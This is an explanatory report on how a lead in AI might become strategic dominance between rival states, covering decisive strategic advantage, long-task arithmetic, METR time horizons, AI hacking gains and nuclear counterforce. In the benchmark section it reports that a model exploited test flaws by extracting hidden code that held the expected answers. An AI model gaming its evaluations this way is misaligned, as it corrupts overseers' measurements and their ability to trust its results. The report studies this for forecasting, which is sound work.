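# Recognising when a lead in AI becomes strategic dominance

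## What separates a lead in AI from strategic dominance?

States, above all the United States and China, are competing over artificial intelligence because governments expect it to affect economic growth, intelligence work and war. A state has a competitive lead when its AI is more capable than its rivals' AI but those rivals can still resist it, retaliate and catch up. Strategic dominance is a position from which one actor can prevail over all rivals and stop them catching up. Researchers disagree about whether AI could put any state in that position. If it could, the move from competitive lead to strategic dominance (the crossing) might happen in a moment or take years, and rivals would have to recognise it from incomplete evidence.

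In a hypothetical rivalry between two nuclear-armed states, A and B, A's best AI systems are about eight months ahead of B's. A's systems have begun to do most of the work of designing and training their successors with little human help, which is known as automated AI research. B's intelligence service reports that A is building data centres unusually fast and that A's armed forces have started to buy the new models. These facts are consistent both with ordinary competition, in which B spends more, copies what it can and catches up, and with the early stage of a process that would leave B unable to refuse any of A's demands.

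*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, lists what a government in B's place could be unsure of: whether AI can produce dominance at all, whether the leader is on course for it, and whether the leader would then use it to threaten B's survival. B might also suspect that A's dominance would not last. Counting data centres helps B judge whether A is on course for dominance but does little to resolve the other uncertainties.

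Official language doesn't help B much either. In a January 2025 executive order, the US pledged to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and a foreign reader cannot tell whether that means leading a market or being able to impose its will on other states. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for loosening AI rules, treats the order as one example of a wider assumption that early advantages in AI turn into a lasting geopolitical edge.

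### Where the idea of dominance through AI comes from

The literature's usual term for strategic dominance is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor might gain one, traces the idea back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one and leave humans far behind. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised this "intelligence explosion" in the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, was warning of its dangers by 2001. Bostrom's contribution began with a 2005 article on the "singleton", a world order with a single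 decision-making agency at the top.

According to Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of everyone else in capability, and it may then use that advantage to form a singleton. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead matters little if progress is slow, but if AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, the leader could make that transition before the runner-up had properly started.

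The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected, in a note that Grace published alongside the summary, that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. The objection is much weaker for a great power, which starts with a large share of the world's resources. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quotes Christiano agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo (2019) had argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that gradual progress might produce such an advantage without an intelligence explosion, though the review withdraws a central part of that argument.

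Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea into American policy debate in 2024 with the essay series *Situational Awareness*. By then, the idea was mainly about states gaining a military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for a "decisive military advantage". AI would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, since rivals could match a gradual one, and it would have to undermine nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to its will. Only the monopoly amounts to strategic dominance in the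 sense defined above. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examine an economic version, in which the leader outgrows everyone else.

Sources differ on whether an actor must be willing to use its power to count as dominant. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts only means that an actor could plausibly bring itself to use, because a plague that kills 99% of humanity is no advantage to a democracy that would never release it. Kokotajlo's review considers only whether an actor has the ability. For a rival, ability is safer to watch. Patell and Guest point out that the people who run a government change, and so do their aims, so a rival could be right about the leading state's peaceful intentions today and wrong in three years.

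An important part of the definition is how much a state would lose in getting its way. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates a decisive advantage, which leaves a state a negligible chance of failing to get its way against any adversary, from an "overwhelming strategic advantage", which lets it get its way with negligible losses. Even if the United States were certain to defeat China, it might lose cities to surviving Chinese warheads or forgo years of trade and growth. Katzke and Futerman similarly observe that the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China today, but will not risk a major city to find out. The weaker state would keep some bargaining power for as long as victory would mean serious losses for the leader, which is one reason to think that a lead becomes dominance over a period of time.

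### From better AI to power over a rival

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how those who expect dominance think it would come about. In their view, automated AI research gives the leader a lead that nobody can close, the leader's AI then produces new weapons and defences, and the leader uses these to neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. A lead has to pass through all three steps to become dominance, and it can stall at any of them. A rival school, which the paper calls the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work without letting any one actor prevail over all others.

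An advantage in chips, money or algorithms can produce strategic dominance only if the resulting systems can do things that a rival's cannot. Recent experience gives some reason to doubt that they will. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet no durable gap in capability followed. This is good evidence about a period in which people did most AI research, but weaker evidence about one in which AI does, because the leader could then use its extra chips to run more AI researchers.

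AI capability then has to be put to military or economic use. Someone who designs a better submarine detector still has to build it, test it at sea and train crews to act on it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe holding that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, and notes that robotics, which might speed up manufacture, has progressed comparatively slowly. For the same reason, Sytsma's model tracks the quality of each side's AI separately from how widely it is deployed and the hardware available to run it. Strategic advantage also depends on who controls the systems. Grace remarks that AI could outperform the rest of humanity put together and still give nobody a strategic advantage if different parties controlled the copies.

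Suppose A needs three years to turn a new design into a weapon in service, while B would need eight months to reach A's present capability (B's catch-up time). B will then have comparable designs long before A's weapon is ready, unless AI shortens those three years. But a cyberweapon needs little beyond computers, so the delay between having the capability and using it could be very short.

Finally, A has to turn those means into power over a rival that reacts. This is the hardest step, and an argument for dominance that ignores B's reactions skips it. B can disperse its missiles, disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, look for allies, steal A's models or try to wreck A's data centres. Theft alone could undo much of A's lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where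 level five means being able to hold off a determined and well-resourced state. Stolen models are of limited use to a state without the chips and skills to run and improve them, so theft would help China more than it would help a small country.

### Why the gap matters and the level does not

Strategic dominance may depend on how far the leader is ahead of its rivals, rather than on being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans at all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of AI capability. People usually assume that at some level N the leader can dominate anyone at level N−1, but there may be no such level. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Delaney makes the same point about superintelligence: if the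 United States reached it a week before China, supremacy would not follow automatically, and a China that always stayed nearly as good would probably keep its independence. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

So the shift to strategic dominance need not coincide with any model release. A could release an impressive system and remain in ordinary competition because B releases a similar one a few months later. A could also become dominant without releasing anything, because B had lost its supply of chips and stopped advancing. Sytsma therefore advises governments to watch for when gaps stop shrinking and start widening, and to rely less on capability milestones. Milestones may still matter where the military effect is abrupt. For example, going from finding most of a rival's missile submarines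 to finding all of them is a small engineering step that would greatly change the strategic balance.

The size of a gap also depends on whether one measures it in time or in capability. If capability, on some suitable index, doubles every *d* months and B follows A's path *L* months behind, then A's capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times B's. With an eight-month lead, A is about 1.6 times as capable as B if the doubling time is twelve months, and 16 times as capable if it is two months. In both cases, B takes eight months to reach A's current level.

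Kokotajlo corrected the 2019 argument, which had confused a lead in ideas, meaning discoveries that only the leader has, with a lead in clock time. Two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart move further apart in metres as they accelerate, but stay three seconds apart. And if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research that everyone can use, faster general progress helps its rivals too, and the lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo still holds that the lead needed for dominance shortens as progress speeds up, from perhaps 30 years in the industrial age to between 0.3 and 3 years if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster. These are guesses from historical analogy. If they are roughly right, A's eight-month lead falls inside the range, and B cannot tell from its length alone how dangerous it is.

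### Deterrence and warning

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, either by threatening to retaliate (deterrence by punishment) or by convincing them that the act would fail (deterrence by denial). Nuclear deterrence works mostly by punishment, so it depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate. A counterforce strike aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. According to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state that could disable all other arsenals at once, without suffering unacceptable damage in return, would have a decisive strategic advantage.

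A state's lead in AI gives it only limited power over a rival that can still retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called nuclear deterrence a key check on the ability of even very advanced states to impose their preferences on weaker ones. Specialists dispute whether AI could remove that check, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is among the works expressing doubt that it necessarily would.

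A state that wants to stop a rival short of dominance may draw a red line, an announced or implied limit that triggers a response if crossed. A red line is easy to draw at a nuclear strike because a strike is a discrete event. Automated AI research, the most common candidate for a red line in AI, develops gradually, as Delaney notes, and the rival could approach it in steps too small to provoke anyone.

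The response might be a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack aims to stop an assault that is about to happen. Katzke and Futerman use "preemptive" for strikes on an unfinished AI project, but by this distinction those strikes are preventive, because the target is not about to attack anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them, through anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Both its feasibility and its wisdom are disputed.

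The warning window is the time between the first reliable sign of the crossing from a lead to dominance and the last moment at which a response can still work. If the sign comes after that moment, there is no window. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive debris on paper filters within weeks, but some senior officials in Washington still did not believe the test had happened. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers an equivalent of those filters unlikely for AI.

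B might raise a false alarm and act on a crossing that is not happening, perhaps by bombing data centres that would never have threatened it. It might also fail to notice a crossing that is under way. With the same evidence, B can reduce its risk of one error only by increasing its risk of the other.

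## How can steady technical progress produce sudden jumps in what AI can do?

State B in the earlier example could follow A's progress closely, see only small, regular improvements, and still find that A's systems can suddenly do something important. Many tasks a government would want from AI, such as breaking into a defended computer network, require a long series of steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the whole attempt. The chance of completing such a task can therefore rise from almost zero to near certainty while performance on each step improves by only a few percentage points.

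### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has 50 steps, an AI system gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error makes the task fail. If success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the others, the system completes the task with probability *p*^50.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Number of steps the system has an even chance of completing |
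|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 95% | 8% | about 14 |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 |

For someone who needs the whole task done, the rise from 95% to 99% turns a system that nearly always fails into one that usually works. On a test of single steps, the same rise would look minor, and an observer might even think progress was slowing. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula behind the last column. A system with per-step accuracy *p* has probability *s* of completing a task of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the system can complete.

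The jump still takes time. If the error rate starts at 5% and halves every four months, the chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 8% to 28%, 53% and then 73% over a year. For a 500-step task, the chance rises at the same pace about 13 months later. So the multiplication rule alone produces a rapid rise that a rival could predict if it was measuring the error rate and knew roughly how many steps the task had.

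The rule assumes that the error rate stays constant during a task and that the system never repairs a mistake. To test what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then fed them words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones.

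Larger models had this problem too, but models that reason at length before answering did not. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, the version trained to reason, completed over 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,100. A change in training method can therefore move a system much further along the table than steady improvement would in the same time.

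Failures can also cluster in particular tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Bad luck accumulating over many steps would not produce that pattern. OpenAI's internal figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, also suggest clustering. In October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the multiplication rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the second figure would have been about 21%.

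Models probably fail many long tasks because of one or two steps they cannot do at all. If a system can do 49 steps perfectly but never manages the fiftieth, its success rate is zero. Once it learns that step, its success rate goes straight to 100%. This jump is harder to foresee than the one in the table, because the system's record on the other 49 steps doesn't help predict it.

Error correction can also produce a jump. If a system makes errors at 5% of steps but notices and repairs four-fifths of them, its effective error rate is 1%. Its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%, even though its first attempt at each step is no better. Repeating the whole task also helps when it is easy to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Ten independent attempts with an 8% chance each give about a 55% chance of at least one success.

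### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about such jumps in language models as the models grew larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Their examples included multi-step reasoning, at which models performed no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

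In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts their argument, a test that credits only completely correct answers will show a sudden rise even if the model's chance of getting each part right is improving smoothly. When they replotted the results with measures that gave partial credit, most of the jumps turned into gentle curves. They accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

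Later work has found some jumps that the choice of scoring doesn't seem to explain. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues compared models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. They found that certain abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* tracked small models during training and found that several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same moment, which would be unlikely if the scoring were responsible.

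*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links these jumps to attention patterns, which are ways of picking out the earlier words that matter for a task. In its experiments, each ability appeared abruptly, just after the model had learned such a pattern, and the timing depended on the random values used to start training. The researchers could make an ability appear early by copying a learned pattern into an earlier version of the same model. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more often. As with the missing fiftieth step, the models could not do the task at all without the pattern.

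These jumps can sometimes be predicted. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings and forecast when each would become able to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in a text. The forecasts relied on an early sign, the formation of a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. This sign predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained the ability, and it typically appeared about 15% of the training run before the ability did. But in an artificial language where the simpler component was useful for other reasons, the sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability from developing. A stricter rule, which combined the sign with other evidence about the mechanism, gave no false alarms in those runs.

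Howe's method works in small models, for abilities whose precursors researchers have already identified. Even if it carried over to a hundred-day training run, it would give about fifteen days' notice, and only to someone able to inspect the model during training. It is of little use at present to B, which doesn't know what A's next important ability will be and cannot look inside A's models.

The dispute about scoring matters less to B than it might seem, because a jump can be an artefact of the score and still be a real change in what a state can do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing score but rises smoothly on a finer one. The finer score is better for forecasting because it shows progress before the task is complete. But the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one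 for someone who needs the whole task done. For example, a state that has nine-tenths of a working attack on a power grid still cannot cause a blackout until it has the rest.

### How fast task length is growing

The best-known attempt to track long tasks is METR's "time horizon", the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. It pays experts to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each AI system several times on every task, and fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the human working time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

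Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in 2023, GPT-5 three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's original study found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November update that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise each year, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

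The trend is smooth because it averages over many tasks, each of which may go from failure to success abruptly. If A's armed forces needed AI to do something that takes experts four working weeks, two more doublings would bring it within reach in about seven months. B could make the same calculation, but the measurements are too uncertain for B to rely on the answer. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 5 hours to 66 would take about 13 months, which is longer than A's eight-month lead.

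One reason for the wide range is that METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It reported in February that its task suite was nearly saturated even after an expansion (METR, 2026). Another reason emerged in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a sound measurement and instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of the rest.

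*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's new measurements, which include longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The models did much worse on the tasks that call for judgement. One was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to become clear. That is the case with choosing a research direction, and how well AI can do this affects how far it can speed up its own development.

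Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Using internal company data, Naam estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

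The evidence for a gap in level is convincing, since METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. The evidence about speed is less convincing, because four months is a short period and other figures from OpenAI show its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rising from 13% in March to 35% in October. A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's current pace, and longer if Naam is right that progress on real work is slower. B should probably expect abilities to reach practical use later than the benchmarks suggest, but not so much later that it could ignore the benchmarks.

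### A recent jump in hacking ability

Hacking is one of the abilities in which a sudden jump would most worry a rival state. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had made a leap in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their systems first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A rival extrapolating that trend would have expected this level of skill around November 2026, not April.

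The index mostly measures exploitation, the ability to turn a known weakness into a working attack. The gain in finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, discoveries of serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a very heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

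An attacker needs to be able both to find flaws and to exploit them. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, better exploitation would have been enough to make whole attacks possible. Results from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which an AI agent tries to carry out a complete attack in a simulated computer network, fit this explanation. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Ten attempts is few enough that a model with a one-in-five chance of success would fail all of them about 11% of the time. Still, the change from no complete attacks to some is the one a defender would care about.

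Whether the model broke the trend depends on which trend one means. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the model is about as good as one would expect given its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. On that view, B's forecast would have failed because it left out a change in what A could build. Mowshowitz also thinks the model crossed a threshold at which AI hacking became frightening, which could happen even if the underlying progress was smooth.

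### Why tests mislead in both directions

A test result describes one version of a model with a particular set of tools and instructions, and any of these can change. The first public comparisons of Mythos Preview used an early version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, and some observers who called the model overhyped had been looking at results from the earlier one. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to show the difference. B would also face the problem that A's strongest models may not be public.

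The result also depends on the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Before a full evaluation, METR tries each model on a small set of tasks, chooses suitable software for it and adjusts that software to prevent avoidable failures. A rival that tested the same model less carefully could underestimate it. The wording of the questions also affects the result. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) put the same questions to 21 models in several wordings. On a set of school mathematics problems, the median model answered 94% correctly in the original wording, 98% in at least one wording and 78% in all of them. A score can therefore miss some of a model's abilities and overstate how reliable others are.

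*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked each one repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between what it could do at least once and what it could do every time was 80 percentage points. These failure rates are higher than a user would meet in ordinary work, because the researchers built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, but they show that a model with a high peak score can still fail often.

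The lapses are becoming rarer in the best models. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gave AI agents four attempts at each of 618 tasks and compared the share they completed at least once with the share they completed every time. In one version of the test, the gap between the two shares was 9 to 11 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and 24 to 26 points for the next three models. Closing that gap could make occasional successes dependable without raising the peak score, and a rival that watched only peak scores would miss the change.

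Which figure B should watch depends on whether A can fail and try again. Someone breaking into a computer network can often try many times and needs to succeed only once, although each failure risks alerting the defender. A model that can do this only occasionally is therefore already dangerous. The same multiplication rule applies to a state that wanted to destroy an opponent's nuclear arsenal, but it would get one attempt and would need nearly every step to work.

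## When would better AI give one state military dominance over another?

To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state with better AI would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, stop the rival from launching them, or intercept them in flight. Its ability to do these things would probably improve gradually, along with its sensors, missiles and software. The strategic effect could still be abrupt, because the few weapons that survive an attack may be enough to destroy the attacker's cities.

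### Destroying every weapon

Suppose B keeps 100 nuclear weapons in separate places and A attacks them all at once. If A destroys each weapon with probability *p*, independently of the others, then A's chance of destroying all 100 is *p*^100, by the same multiplication rule that applies to long tasks.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 1,000 survives |
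|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

As A improves from 90% to 95%, its chance of disarming B stays below 1%, so B could reasonably conclude that its deterrent is as safe as before. If A then improves to 99.9%, its chance of disarming B rises to 90%.

The table treats B's weapons as separate targets, but many of them may be hidden together. In the 80,000 Hours interview mentioned earlier, Sam Winter-Levy notes that one missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine would hardly be a victory for the attacker. If B has four submarines at sea and A has a 95% chance of destroying each, A has an 81% chance of destroying all four. If B has twelve at sea, A's chance of destroying them all falls to 54%.

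Missile defence makes A's task easier. If A destroys 95% of B's weapons on the ground and intercepts 80% of the rest, only 1% of B's weapons get through, the same as after a 99% effective strike with no defences. If A intercepts 98% of the rest, the result is the same as after a 99.9% effective strike.

A's government might also tolerate some retaliation. At 99% per weapon, A has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100, but a 92% chance of leaving no more than two. Specialists disagree about how much the size of the surviving force matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think it makes little difference as long as some weapons survive, while US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, reports that Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think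 even a 95% effective strike would leave the stakes unchanged. How reliable A's strike must be therefore depends partly on how much retaliation its government would accept, which B cannot work out from A's technology.

### When interceptors become cheaper than missiles

Stopping a missile has so far cost more than building one. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. In his example, state B's missile costs $1 million and the interceptor state A needs to stop it costs $10 million, so A must spend ten dollars for every dollar B spends. If AI cuts A's cost to $100,000 and B's stays the same, A needs to spend only ten cents for every dollar B spends. B can then no longer protect its deterrent just by building more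 missiles.

Even if the cost of interceptors falls smoothly, the advantage shifts from B, which buys missiles, to A, which buys interceptors, at a particular price. If their budgets are equal, it shifts when an interceptor costs as much as a missile. If A can spend three times as much as B, it shifts earlier, when an interceptor still costs $3 million, three times the price of a missile.

Pimpale expects such a fall because most of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from intellectual work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration, sales and legal work for another 21% to 22%. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The difference is mainly the cost of design and qualification tests, which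 is spread over a small number of units. Military equipment has further costs for documentation and security clearances, which AI could also reduce.

These figures support a large saving, but it isn't clear that it would be as large as the example needs. If AI made all the research, administration and sales work free, the two companies would still have 31% to 51% of their present costs. To reduce their costs to a tenth of the present level, they would also have to cut the rest, including welding, assembly and bought-in parts, by between two-thirds and four-fifths. That might be possible if their suppliers automated too. But the example assumes that the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, whereas Pimpale's article forecasts that military hardware could become about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would reduce the interceptor's price only to $1 million, the same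 as the missile's.

A may also need several interceptors for each missile. Pimpale's longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the accuracy of existing American interceptors at 55%. At that rate, and if misses are independent, A would need nine interceptors for a 99.9% chance of stopping one missile. At $100,000 each, they would cost $900,000, barely less than the missile. If the missile also released ten decoys that A couldn't tell from the warhead, A would have to shoot at eleven objects, at a cost of $9.9 million. A therefore needs better AI to do more than make interceptors cheaply. It might also improve their aim and pick out the decoys.

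B's costs would fall as well, unless its AI was far behind. Suppose AI halves the cost of both missiles and interceptors every year for whoever has the best systems, and B follows eight months later. B then pays about 1.6 times what it would pay with A's systems, which improves A's ratio only from 10:1 to about 6:1. A would need a lead of more than three years to reach parity this way.

### The case for a disarming strike

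Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do to carry out a counterforce strike without suffering devastating retaliation. It would have to keep the other side from launching on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack. It would also have to find and destroy the other side's submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, destroy the missiles in its hardened silos, and intercept whatever survived. The attacker's leaders would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that each of these is physically possible and that deterrence has lasted because doing all of them at the necessary scale costs too much.

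Pimpale expects AI to make three of the six much easier. A state that could build satellites and underwater drones cheaply might track submarines with them. It might also put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, an idea the United States dropped after the 1980s because of its cost. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could cut the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo. The satellites used to track submarines would also help find mobile launchers, and faster missiles would leave less time to launch on warning.

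The longer assessment sets this between 2032 and 2038. It assumes that AI has kept improving at roughly its recent pace and that either the United States or China is well ahead, but it doesn't assume superintelligence. A state with a sufficient lead would need an estimated two to five years to build the necessary forces. The attacker would have its best chance in peacetime, when most mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea.

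This forecast already looks too slow on software. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day programming tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but METR's latest estimates, described earlier, are that it already succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a working week. Military development may not speed up as much. According to the longer assessment, even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments and report the results. If building and testing take three years of a ten-year programme, the programme would still take three years even if AI did everything else instantly.

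### Why near-certainty is hard to reach

The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest reply to such arguments in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that AI could make an attacker highly confident in a disarming strike against a state that has arranged its forces well. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and many depend on hardware and people. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so it could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

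To establish with 95% confidence that a procedure fails less than once in a thousand attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. A can't test a whole attack on B, only its missiles, sensors and software separately. It can simulate the rest, but the simulation will be only as good as A's knowledge of B's secrets. A might therefore have a 90% chance of disarming B without knowing it, or wrongly believe that it has one.

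Lalwani asks how a president would respond if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that no attempt to fool the system had worked, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders didn't use their nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union in the 1940s, partly because they didn't want to start another war or expected the public to object.

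This argument is strong against a surprise attack but weaker against dominance, since A may not need to attack. Pimpale's longer assessment considers a state that builds up its forces openly so that its rival gives in without a fight. This works only if B finds the threat credible, and B can't test A's chances any better than A can. An open build-up also gives B time to respond.

B would have many ways to do so. Fearon points out that if a general chooses between routes by tossing a coin, no intelligence, however great, can predict the choice without more information. B could choose where to move its launchers in the same way. This would stop an opponent from predicting their positions, but a satellite could still spot them.

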